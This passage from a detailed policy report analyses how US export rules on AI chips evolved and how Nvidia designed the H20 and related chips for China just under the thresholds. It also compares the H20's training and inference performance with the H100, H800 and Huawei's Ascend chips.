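DeepSeek's results can support the view that the cut to NVLink hardly mattered. The company trained a leading model in two months, and a detail in its technical report suggests that NVLink had capacity to spare. Each token could have used an average of 3.2 experts per server without extra delay from NVLink, but V3 used eight experts across up to four servers, or two per server when it used all four. The bottleneck was InfiniBand, which the H800's designers had not slowed. Limiting the number of servers per token, overlapping the work and reserving processor blocks would also have been useful on a cluster of H100s with the same network adapters.

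This evidence is limited because DeepSeek had already designed V3 to place little load on NVLink. A company that wanted to use tensor parallelism would have lost more. DeepSeek also published no matching run on H100s, so its figures don't show the size of the slowdown. V3 used 39 to 44 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak, but it did most of its heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and it used only about a fifth of that. Slow links may explain some of the shortfall, along with the reserved blocks and idle time in the pipeline, which took up about a tenth of each training step.

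The cut also meant extra engineering work. DeepSeek had to write its own scheduling method and communication software, and the need to limit traffic over the links between chips influenced the model's design. A less skilled team might have suffered the full slowdown that experts had predicted. The work may also have given DeepSeek a lasting skill at keeping costs down. The Low Down, a business newsletter, published parts of an unofficial transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026. In it, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, appears to say that American companies have not developed the same skill because they do not have to. Liang has not confirmed the transcript.

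A shortage of chips was harder to work around. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". With eight times as many chips, DeepSeek could at best have trained V3 in about a week, or done eight times as much computation in the same two months. By comparison, a 30 per cent slowdown would add about two and a half weeks to a two-month run.

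Liang had made the same complaint before V3 came out. In a July 2024 interview translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A chip shortage would hurt Chinese developers more because, by Liang's estimate, they needed up to four times as much computing power as the world's best developers to get the same results. Liang attributed half of the gap to less efficient models and training and half to less efficient use of data.

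It is unclear how severe DeepSeek's shortage was. ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview cited a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that the company had access to more than 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, far more than it had acknowledged. If he is right, the 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster were a small part of its total, although other chips may have been in use for research or serving customers.

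On balance, a capable developer could manage with the slower link, while limits on the number of chips were a more serious constraint. The 2022 rule imposed only the link cut on H800 buyers and let Nvidia sell as many of the chips as it could make. BIS later concluded that such chips could train models almost as well as the originals.

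## The H20: less computing power, more memory bandwidth

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) published a rule that replaced its 2022 chip limits. BIS had reviewed those limits and found that some chips they didn't cover "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips they did. The A800 and H800 fit that description. BIS was especially worried about the largest AI models, which it thought could help with target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks.

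BIS dropped the condition on interconnect bandwidth that Nvidia had used. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release from the bureau on the same day, announced the change. The limit on computing power stayed at 4,800, but any chip that reached it now needed a licence, whatever its interconnect bandwidth, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

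BIS still thought that links between chips mattered for training. In the same rule, it asked the public to suggest chips it could exempt because their hardware would stop anyone from combining them in large numbers. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate with each other, but with data transfer between the product and the outside limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. This limit was far stricter than the 600 gigabytes per second in the 2022 rule.

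The new rule also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

### The limits in entry 3A090

In place of the link condition, BIS introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres. It also split entry 3A090 into two parts. Part 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, those with either:

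- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Part 3A090.b covers weaker chips that BIS thought a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. These have either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

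Chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall under the entry only if their makers design or market them for data centres, a condition that mattered mainly for gaming cards.

BIS defined die area so that a maker couldn't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon to the package. The calculation includes only logic dies (dies that process data) with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon's surface and are standard in advanced processors. An extra die with older, flat transistors therefore doesn't count. But the definition includes "all die area" of an advanced logic die, with no deduction for circuits the maker has switched off, and Nvidia's design for the H20 depended on that rule.

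### Why BIS added performance density

BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around the limit on computing power by combining more, smaller chips to match a restricted one. It had made this easier in one respect by dropping the link condition, because a chip below the limit could now have links of any speed. In their October 2023 analysis, Patel and colleagues warned that someone could build an AI supercomputer by using high-bandwidth links to connect chips that each stayed below the performance limit.

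Suppose a maker divided the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, and an area of about 204 square millimetres. Fast links could make the four work almost like the original. But dividing a chip reduces its TPP and area by the same factor, so each quarter would still have the H100's density of 19.4. That is more than three times the limit of 5.92, so each would need a licence.

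The density limit of 5.92 is roughly what a chip the size of the H100 would have at the older TPP limit, since 4,800 divided by a die area of 811 square millimetres is 5.92. It therefore limits smaller chips to about the same TPP per square millimetre.

But the density conditions apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If Nvidia divided the H100 into ten chips instead of four, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and would be outside 3A090 despite its density of 19.4. BIS had made the workaround harder but not impossible. A buyer would need ten chips to replace one H100, each with its own packaging, memory and connections.

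Even with this floor, the density limit covered some modest products. Patel and colleagues were surprised that it blocked Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card that they considered "significantly under the bar that even China hawks want restricted". The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940, less than half the main limit, but its die is small, at just under 300 square millimetres. This gives it a density of about 6.6, which places it in 3A090.a.

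### The notification exception

The 2022 rule had divided chips into those that could go to China freely and those that BIS would normally refuse to license. The 2023 rule added a middle category. Under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), an exporter could ship a data-centre chip in 3A090.b to China without a licence if it notified BIS in advance and the government did not object. The exception also applied to the most powerful chips not meant for data centres.

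The exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment under it. BIS and other agencies then had 25 calendar days to review the sale. If they objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Otherwise, it received a confirmation number and could make all the shipments under the order. The exception did not cover sales to military users. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the notification requirement as a way for the government to collect information about exports of less advanced chips.

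Nvidia could have designed its next China chip for this middle category. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 on a die the size of the H100's would have a density just under 5.9 and fall under 3A090.b. It would have had about twice the computing power of the H20. But the government could have blocked any new order, so customers planning large data centres could not have counted on a steady supply. Nvidia instead kept the H20 outside 3A090, so it needed no licence or notification unless the buyer or intended use was restricted.

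### The highest TPP outside 3A090

How much computing power a data-centre chip could have without falling under 3A090 depended on its die area. The ceiling follows from the limits:

- Below a TPP of 1,600, no condition applies, whatever the density.
- From 1,600, any density of 3.2 or more puts the chip in one part of the entry or the other. To stay out, its TPP must be below 3.2 times its area.
- From 2,400, a density of 1.6 is enough to put the chip in the entry, so its TPP must be below 1.6 times its area.
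- From 4,800, the entry covers every chip.

A chip can therefore have a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 only if its area is more than 500 square millimetres, because 3.2 × 500 = 1,600. Above that area, the TPP limit rises until it reaches 2,400 at 750 square millimetres, where the stricter density condition starts to apply. The limit then stays at 2,400 until the area exceeds 1,500 square millimetres, because 1.6 × 1,500 = 2,400. It rises again to 4,800 at 3,000 square millimetres.

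| Die area, square millimetres | TPP must be below |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 1,600 |
| 500 to 750 | 3.2 × area |
| 750 to 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 1.6 × area |
| Over 3,000 | 4,800 |

In practice, a single die could not get past the third row. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. A maker can put several dies in one package, but BIS adds up their computing power and area. Two dies of the H100's size total 1,628 square millimetres, which allows a TPP of about 2,600. If the same dies were sold as two separate chips, each could have a TPP of nearly 2,400, or almost 4,800 in total. A maker that wanted to sell China as much computing power as possible without a licence therefore had little reason to build multi-die chips, and its best choice for a single chip was one large die with a TPP just under 2,400.

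### Three chips within 23 days

A week after BIS published the rule, Patel and colleagues concluded that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules" with another special chip for China, even if the design was entirely new. They thought the density limit would push Nvidia back to about the level of the V100, its chip from 2017.

Sixteen days later, on 9 November, Patel, Nishball and Xie changed their minds. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), they reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new products, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. They described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". BIS had published the rule just 23 days earlier, and its general effective date was eight days away.

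Full specifications leaked through the Chinese press, and Tom's Hardware published them in *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*. A retailer's listings gave the same figures in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*. The table uses those specifications to compare each chip with the limits. Its die areas are those of the Nvidia designs the three products are based on.

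| | H20 | L20 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit rate, trillion operations per second | 296 | 239 | 193 |
| Peak 16-bit rate, trillion operations per second | 148 | 119.5 | 96.5 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 1,912 | 1,544 |
| Die area, square millimetres | about 814 | about 609 | just under 300 |
| Performance density | about 2.9 | about 3.1 | about 5.2 |
| TPP ceiling for that area | 2,400 | about 1,949 | 1,600 |
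| Margin below the ceiling | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 864 | 300 |
| NVLink, gigabytes per second | 900 | none | none |

Each chip is just under a different part of the TPP ceiling. The H20's die is large enough that its ceiling is a flat 2,400. Its density of 2.9 would have allowed a slightly higher TPP if the density limit were 3.2 at every TPP level, but the limit falls to 1.6 once TPP reaches 2,400. The L20's die is in the range where the ceiling rises with die area, so its density had to stay below 3.2. The L2's density is far above 3.2, but the density limit doesn't apply because its TPP is below 1,600.

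All three chips are within 4 per cent of their ceilings, which is unlikely to be an accident. Nvidia evidently started with the dies it had and reduced the computing power of each until the product was just outside 3A090.

The L20 and L2 are plug-in cards from the Ada Lovelace family, which Nvidia also uses for graphics. Tom's Hardware expected them to serve the same markets as Nvidia's faster L40 and L40S, which now needed licences for export to China. Neither the L20 nor the L2 has NVLink, so both are poorly suited to training large models on many chips.

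The L2 is one of the small, dense chips that the 1,600 floor exempts. About ten L2s have the same total TPP as one H100. But each L2 can exchange data with the others only over PCIe, at 64 gigabytes per second counting both directions, while the parts of an H100 share data inside one die. The floor was therefore a smaller loophole for training than total TPP suggests, at least when the small chips lacked fast links.

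### How Nvidia made the H20

When the specifications first leaked, it was unclear which chip the H20 used. Tom's Hardware thought it was either a heavily cut-down H100 or a new chip from the same family, Hopper. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* (2023) identified the die as the GH100, which the H100 also uses, and gave the H20's density as 2.9. That density and the H20's TPP of 2,368 support the identification, because they imply an area of about 817 square millimetres, almost exactly that of the H100's die.

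Nvidia thus used a full-size die and disabled most of its capacity for AI arithmetic. A smaller die would have been cheaper to make, but its TPP limit would also have been lower. A die of 500 square millimetres, for example, would have had to stay below 1,600. Patel and colleagues had written in October that Nvidia could not lower a chip's density by adding blank silicon, because the rule was written to prevent that. Disabling circuits on an advanced die had the same effect, however, because those circuits still counted towards the area but added nothing to the TPP.

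Nvidia cut the H20's 16-bit arithmetic for AI more than its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H20's 16-bit rate is 148 trillion operations per second, or 15 per cent of the H100's 989 trillion. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use the tensor cores, it reaches 44 trillion. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), a description of a research machine that uses H100s, lists 66.9 trillion for the H100, so the H20 kept about two-thirds. If Nvidia had only switched off whole processor blocks, both rates should have fallen by about the same share. Nvidia must therefore also have reduced what the tensor cores can do in the remaining blocks. This cut helped most with compliance, because a chip's TPP is based on its highest result, which comes from the tensor cores. The ordinary 32-bit rate would give a TPP of only 1,408 (44 × 32).

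The H20 also lost nearly all of the H100's 64-bit speed, which fell from about 34 trillion operations per second to 1 trillion. As with the H800, this cut made no difference under 3A090. It also had only a limited effect under the separate control on Chinese supercomputers, which covers machines that reach either 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers within the specified volume. A machine would need 100,000 H20s to reach the first threshold but only about 4,500 to reach the second.

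Nvidia had no reason to slow the links, and it gave the H20 the same NVLink bandwidth as the H100. The first Tom's Hardware article said the new products would have reduced NVLink connections, but its table listed 900 gigabytes per second for the H20, as did later retail listings. PCIe brings the total to 1,028 gigabytes per second, well above the 600 in the 2022 rule, although the H20 would also have been exempt under that rule because its TPP is below 4,800.

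Neither rule limited memory, so Nvidia could improve it. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the standard H100, and reads it about a fifth faster.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate, trillion operations per second | about 989 | about 988 | 148 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| NVLink, gigabytes per second | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 96 |
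| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H800 had kept the H100's computing power but slowed the links between chips. The H20 restored the full link speed but cut computing power by 85 per cent. This was a much more severe cut for training, because programmers can sometimes arrange for data to move while a chip is computing, but they cannot make the chip exceed its peak computing rate. Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth, and Patel and colleagues expected the H20 to do it over 20 per cent faster than the H100.

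Their earlier prediction was close to correct on computing power. The V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000, and the H20's TPP is only 18 per cent higher. But they missed how much Nvidia could improve memory and NVLink bandwidth. The V100 has about 900 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 300 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. The H20 has more than four times the memory bandwidth and three times the NVLink bandwidth. In October they had written that no hardware allowed by the rule could run large language models efficiently, which assumed that computing power was the main constraint.

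### What the design cost Nvidia

Tom's Hardware questioned why Nvidia would cut down such an expensive chip when it already had the A30, an older and cheaper GPU that was faster than the H20 in 16-bit and 64-bit calculations. One reason is that the A30 was itself too fast for the export limits, since its 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 2,640 and put it in 3A090.b. The A30 also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, a quarter of the H20's, so an operator would need more chips to hold a large model.

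Using the H100's die was still costly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Tom's Hardware reported that the H20 sold for $12,000 to $15,000 in early 2024, and an eight-chip server for about $200,000, compared with $280,000 for an H800 server. Nvidia may have lowered the cost by using some dies with too many defects for an H100. But the H20 also needed CoWoS, the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its stacks of fast memory. Patel and colleagues had expected CoWoS supply to catch up with demand by mid-2024, but dropped that forecast when they learned of the H20.

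The leaked schedule had production of the H20 starting in December 2023, but the chip did not go on sale until early 2024. Nvidia sold it in small batches at first, with wider availability due in the second quarter. When sales began, Nvidia had been without a high-end data-centre chip to sell in China for about four months, according to Tom's Hardware.

Even so, Nvidia had samples ready remarkably soon after BIS published the rule. It could start from a finished design, as it had with the A800, and it may also have started early. BIS wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees, through which it consults industry, on revising the limits in 3A090. Chipmakers had expected a ban on the A800 and H800 for months. Nvidia therefore probably had some idea of what was coming, though none of this proves that it knew the exact numbers in advance. Commerce Secretary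 Gina Raimondo soon warned publicly against redesigning chips around the limits.

### A fixed ceiling on computing power

BIS kept the same TPP and density limits when it issued a new version of the entry in January 2025. In 2024 it had also begun to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips such as the H20 use. The restriction covers memory stacks sold separately. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that it does not apply to stacks that a maker has already packaged with a processor. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore need a licence to buy the memory alone, but this control did not cover the same kind of memory inside an H20.

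Del Sozzo and colleagues identify the H20, L20 and L2 as the fastest chips that Nvidia could export under the January 2025 version of the limits. By then the gap in computing power had grown. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and the B300, Nvidia's top data-centre GPU of 2025, has 23.6 times. The ceiling had stayed at 2,400 TPP for a large single-die chip while the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years.

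Memory bandwidth improved more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the B300's memory is much less than 23.6 times as fast as the H20's. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the B200, a slightly older chip in the same family, at 8,000 gigabytes per second, only twice the H20's 4,000. The export limits left the H20 further and further behind in computing power, but Nvidia could still give a chip for China the fastest memory it could fit.

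## What the H20 can do in use

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, but it can generate a language model's answers faster because it has more memory bandwidth. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s, and engineers at several of them have published measurements of what the chip does well and badly.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference has two stages, prefill followed by decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens together, so the chip can load a parameter from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to read the parameters again for each token, so the arithmetic units are often idle until data arrives.

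To compare chips, engineers count the operations that a job needs for each byte it reads from memory. Every chip has a break-even point, which is its peak computing rate divided by its memory bandwidth. At 16 bits:

- H100: 989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second = about 295 operations per byte
- H20: 148 trillion ÷ 4.0 trillion = 37 operations per byte

If a job needs fewer operations per byte than this, memory bandwidth limits its speed. If it needs more, computing power does.

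Below 37 operations per byte read from memory, memory bandwidth limits both the H20 and the H100. The H20 is about 19 per cent faster in this range because its bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s for the H100. The H20 reaches its peak computing rate at 37 operations per byte, while the H100 continues to get faster up to 295. The H100 catches up with the H20 at about 44 operations per byte, and from 295 upwards it is 6.7 times as fast.

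*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives break-even points of about 590 and 74 for 8-bit numbers. These are twice the 16-bit figures because both chips perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The comparison stays the same because 8-bit parameters are half the size, so a job also needs twice as many operations per byte.

Decode for a single user needs only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Serving several users at once raises that number, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each user's token. The number of operations per byte therefore equals the number of users, which engineers call the batch size.

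The table applies this to a model with 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, which take up 60 gigabytes. It gives the theoretical maximum output for all users combined.

| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 56 | 119% |
| 32 | 2,133 | 1,787 | 119% |
| 44 | 2,467 | 2,457 | 100% |
| 128 | 2,467 | 7,147 | 35% |
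| 295 | 2,467 | 16,471 | 15% |

Real models usually stay limited by memory for longer than the table suggests. One reason is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them. As Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MegaScale-Infer*, a paper from ByteDance and Peking University, each user has a separate cache. The chip can read the parameters once for many users, but it must read each user's cache separately.

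The other reason is the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek and many other developers use. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which sends each token to two of its eight experts. A batch of 156 tokens would be enough to use an A100's full computing power on an ordinary model. In Mixtral, each expert receives only 39 of those tokens on average, so the expert layers can use at most a quarter of that power.

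Liu combined both effects in a calculation for a model like DeepSeek-V3 running on 16 H20s, with 64 users who each have about 8,000 tokens in the cache. Decode needed about 11 operations per byte, far below the H20's 8-bit break-even point of 74. Each step, which gives every user one token, took at least 19.7 milliseconds for reading memory and 3.0 for computing. The memory would be full at about 70 users, long before computing power became the limit. These times are calculated minimums, not measurements, but they explain why a chip with so little computing power can suit this work.

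At prefill, however, the H20 is much slower than the H100. Liu estimates that the same model needs 606 trillion operations to read a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. At half their peak rates, sixteen H20s would take 256 milliseconds and sixteen H100s would take 38.

### The claim that the H20 is 20 per cent faster

Before mass production of the H20 began, Patel and colleagues predicted that the chip would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. This is the best-known figure for the H20's performance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, repeated it in April 2025 when it urged the government to block further sales.

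The H20's 19 per cent advantage in memory bandwidth over the H100 accounts for nearly all of the claimed 20 per cent gain in inference speed. Its larger memory may account for the rest, because it leaves more room for users' caches. But the claim is true only of decode, and only while the number of users is small enough for memory to be the bottleneck. For long prompts or large batches, the H100 can be several times as fast.

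### DeepSeek-R1 at Ant Group

The most detailed measurements come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs its models on very large clusters of H20s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how its engineers served DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3. They ran prefill on one server with eight H20s and decode on two other servers with 16 in total. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a prefill server processed 16,500 input tokens per second and a decode server generated 5,700 output tokens per second.

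Ant offers three levels of service, each with a limit on how long a user waits for each new token.

| Service level | Maximum time per token, milliseconds | Users per chip | Output per chip, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 48 | 714 |
| Pro | 50 | 32 | 675 |
| Max | 30 | 12 | 423 |

Increasing the number of users per chip by 50 per cent, from 32 to 48, raises output by only 6 per cent. If reading the parameters were still the main bottleneck, output would have risen much more. Zhang and colleagues write that both computing and communication between chips approach their limits at large batch sizes.

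Another of their tests shows the bottleneck moving from memory to computing power. Ant uses speculative decoding, in which a small add-on to the model predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. Checking more tokens takes more computation but hardly any more reading from memory. With one user per chip, predicting more tokens at a time raised output from 43 tokens per second to 52, because the H20 had computing power to spare. With 32 users, it cut output from 675 to 554, because the chip had no spare capacity and checking wrong predictions took time away from useful work.

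This is consistent with Liu's estimate that memory is the main limit, because the set-ups differ. Liu's calculation was for 64 users on 16 chips, where every chip had to hold a full copy of the users' caches. Ant had 32 users on each of its 16 chips, or 512 in total, and could fit that many because it divided the caches among the chips.

Ant's H20s generated much less text than faster chips under heavy load. DeepSeek's H800s average 1,850 output tokens per second each when running V3 and R1, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Ant's best figure was 714, or 39 per cent of that. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), an engineering report on open-source software for running models, gives results for 96 H100s. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens per second, about three times as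 many as Ant's, and generated 22,300 output tokens per second, about four times as many.

The comparison with the H100s somewhat exaggerates the gap. The H100s' prompts were only 2,000 tokens long, so they had less cached text to process for each new token, and Ant also had to keep waiting times within its limits. Even so, the differences are so large that the H20 is very unlikely to beat the H100 at serving many users at once.

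### One user at a time

The H20 does much better when speed for a single user matters more than total output. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) reports results for a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, run on eight H20s of a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 96. The server generated up to 271 tokens per second for one user. The best reported figure for Nvidia's much newer B300 was 383.7.

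The B300 was therefore 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 45.6 times the peak computing rate. The last ratio compares the B300's 4-bit speed with the H20's 8-bit speed, because the H20 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 result came from a separate test, so differences in software may explain part of the narrow gap. But the B300's much higher computing rate clearly did little to speed up this kind of work.

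Serving one user at a time on eight chips is expensive. With prompts near the model's maximum length of a million tokens, the fastest set-up had no memory left for a second user. When the engineers set up the H20s to serve many users, each server generated about 4,670 tokens per second across all its users. Reading a million-token prompt took 43.7 seconds, even on four servers.

### Output for the money

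For heavy workloads, the H20's main attraction was its price. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, puts the cost of an H20 machine at about 35 per cent of that of an H800 machine. At that ratio, Ant's H20s generated about 10 per cent more text for the same money than DeepSeek's H800s.

But the result depends heavily on the price ratio. At the server prices Tom's Hardware reported in early 2024, the H20 cost 71 per cent as much as the H800 and would have generated only about half as much text for the money. By then the H800 could no longer be legally sold in China, so it wasn't a realistic option for most buyers.

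ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer gives the H20 only the work it does best, which is attention, the part of the model that reads the users' caches. The model's experts run on L40S cards, which have less memory bandwidth but more computing power for their price. Zhu and colleagues tested this combination on three mixture-of-experts models with 132 to 317 billion parameters, requiring an average of no more than 150 milliseconds per token. For the same hardware cost, the two cards together generated up to 1.86 times as much text as H20s alone running TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving software.

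### Inference as part of building a model

BIS chose its October 2023 limits mainly with training in mind. At the time, companies used inference mostly to run finished models. IFP argues that this changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning tends to produce better answers, so a company with more inference capacity can get better results from the same model.

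Developers also began to use much more inference to build models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Generating the attempts is inference, and they tend to get longer as the model learns to reason. Developers also use inference to generate text for training other models.

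Inference could take up a large share of the work. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports measurements from a reinforcement learning run in which a model with 8 billion parameters practised software engineering. Generating text took 54 per cent of the time in each round, and updating the parameters took 23 per cent. In a much larger run for Alibaba's coding product Qoder, on more than 3,000 GPUs, engineers assigned five GPUs to generation for every one that updated the model.

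A developer can use different chips for the two jobs because the generating machines only need to send back finished text and occasionally receive updated parameters. Zhong and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model, generating text on 32 H20s in one data centre and updating the model on H800s in another. For the same hardware cost, they completed 1.23 to 1.31 times as much work as with H800s alone. This calculation also used their low price for the H20, so a smaller price difference would reduce the gain.

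Whether the H20 is good value for generation depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which they treated as costing about the same, on two kinds of exercise:

- **Mathematics problems** took a few turns with long reasoning in each, so most of the work was decode. The H20s needed 49 to 79 per cent of the H800s' time.
- **A game called FrozenLake** took 20 to 100 turns, and the model had to process a growing history as it played, so most of the work was prefill. Here the H800s needed as little as 53 per cent of the H20s' time.

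These results compare H800s with three times as many H20s, so the figures per chip are different. On the mathematics problems, one H20 did about 40 to 70 per cent as much work as one H800. The H20s did better overall on these problems because they were cheap enough to buy in larger numbers. In the game, one H800 did up to 5.7 times as much work as one H20, close to the 6.7-fold difference in computing power.

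In a larger test, Gao and colleagues used 32 H800s to update the model and compared three sets of chips of roughly equal cost for generating its output. A mixture of 64 H800s and 24 H20s was the fastest. Each round took 1.30 to 1.68 times as long with 208 H20s, and 1.12 to 1.37 times as long with 72 H800s. Many of the tasks involved agents, models that act over many turns and repeatedly read new material, which the H20 does slowly. The H20 was therefore most useful to companies that also had faster chips.

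BIS's limit on computing power still slowed the H20 in updating a model's parameters and processing prompts (prefill), but it did little to slow the generation of long answers. This difference mattered more once developers needed large amounts of generated text to improve their models.

### Training on H20s

A company with enough H20s could also use them for conventional training. It would need about 13,700 H20s to match the peak 16-bit computing rate of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. At $12,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $164 million. Such a large cluster would spend more time on communication between chips, although the H20's full-speed NVLink would reduce the delay within each server.

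Tencent may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP points out that the model's public code mentions the chips, and that a separate analysis of the model's training supports the idea. But the code's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts an already trained model, so they don't prove that Tencent used H20s for the main training run. IFP estimates that the full run would have taken four to nine months on about 2,700 H20s. It thinks Tencent probably used a larger cluster, which would have raised questions under the separate US rule on supercomputers.

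### A million chips and orders for more

IFP estimated that China had roughly a million H20s by April 2025, based on outside estimates of how many Nvidia made in 2024 rather than a count of deliveries. IFP also cites a report in The Information that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of additional H20s. At about $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, which would have more than doubled China's total. Reuters had reported in February that orders were rising as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models.

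The 1.3 million H20s ordered equal about 200,000 H100s in peak computing power, but nearly 1.6 million in memory bandwidth. The smaller figure is similar to the number of GPUs in Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, which was then one of the largest in the world. A limit based on computing power reflects only the smaller figure, but the larger one is a better measure for generating text with few users per chip.

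### The alternative from Huawei

Export limits barred Nvidia's best chips from China, so Chinese companies' main alternative to the H20 was Huawei's Ascend series, whose newest chip in early 2025 was the 910C. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

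IFP gives the same 60 per cent as a reported figure for inference and concludes that the H20 was far more powerful than the 910C at this task. That conclusion also depends on the claim that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100, which is plausible for decode with few users. The 910C should have been faster for training and prefill. McGuire notes that its specifications on paper approach those of the H100, whereas the H20 has far less computing power. The H20 was also already established in Chinese companies' software, as the serving systems at Ant, Alibaba and ByteDance show.

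Huawei's bigger problem was supply. McGuire reports that the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce enough processor dies for many more chips but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. US rules restricted this memory when it was sold separately, but not when it was inside an H20. Even the highest of these estimates was less than a third of the number of H20s that three Chinese companies had on order.

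## Licensing the H20, from the April 2025 letter to the revenue deal

On 2 December 2023, three weeks after Nvidia's plans for the H20 became public, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers at a defence forum in California that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reported that she singled out Nvidia. The government first required a licence for the H20 494 days later, on 9 April 2025. IFP estimates that China had about a million of the chips by then.

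Raimondo complained in the same speech that BIS had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of "a few fighter jets". The small budget can't fully explain the delay, because BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and reissued entry 3A090 in January 2025 without restricting the H20 either time. Officials may have thought the chip acceptable because they had set their limits mainly to hinder training, which the H20 does slowly. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had sold the H20 "with the approval of the previous administration". She didn't say what form this approval took, and the chip had not needed a licence.

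### A licence requirement in a letter

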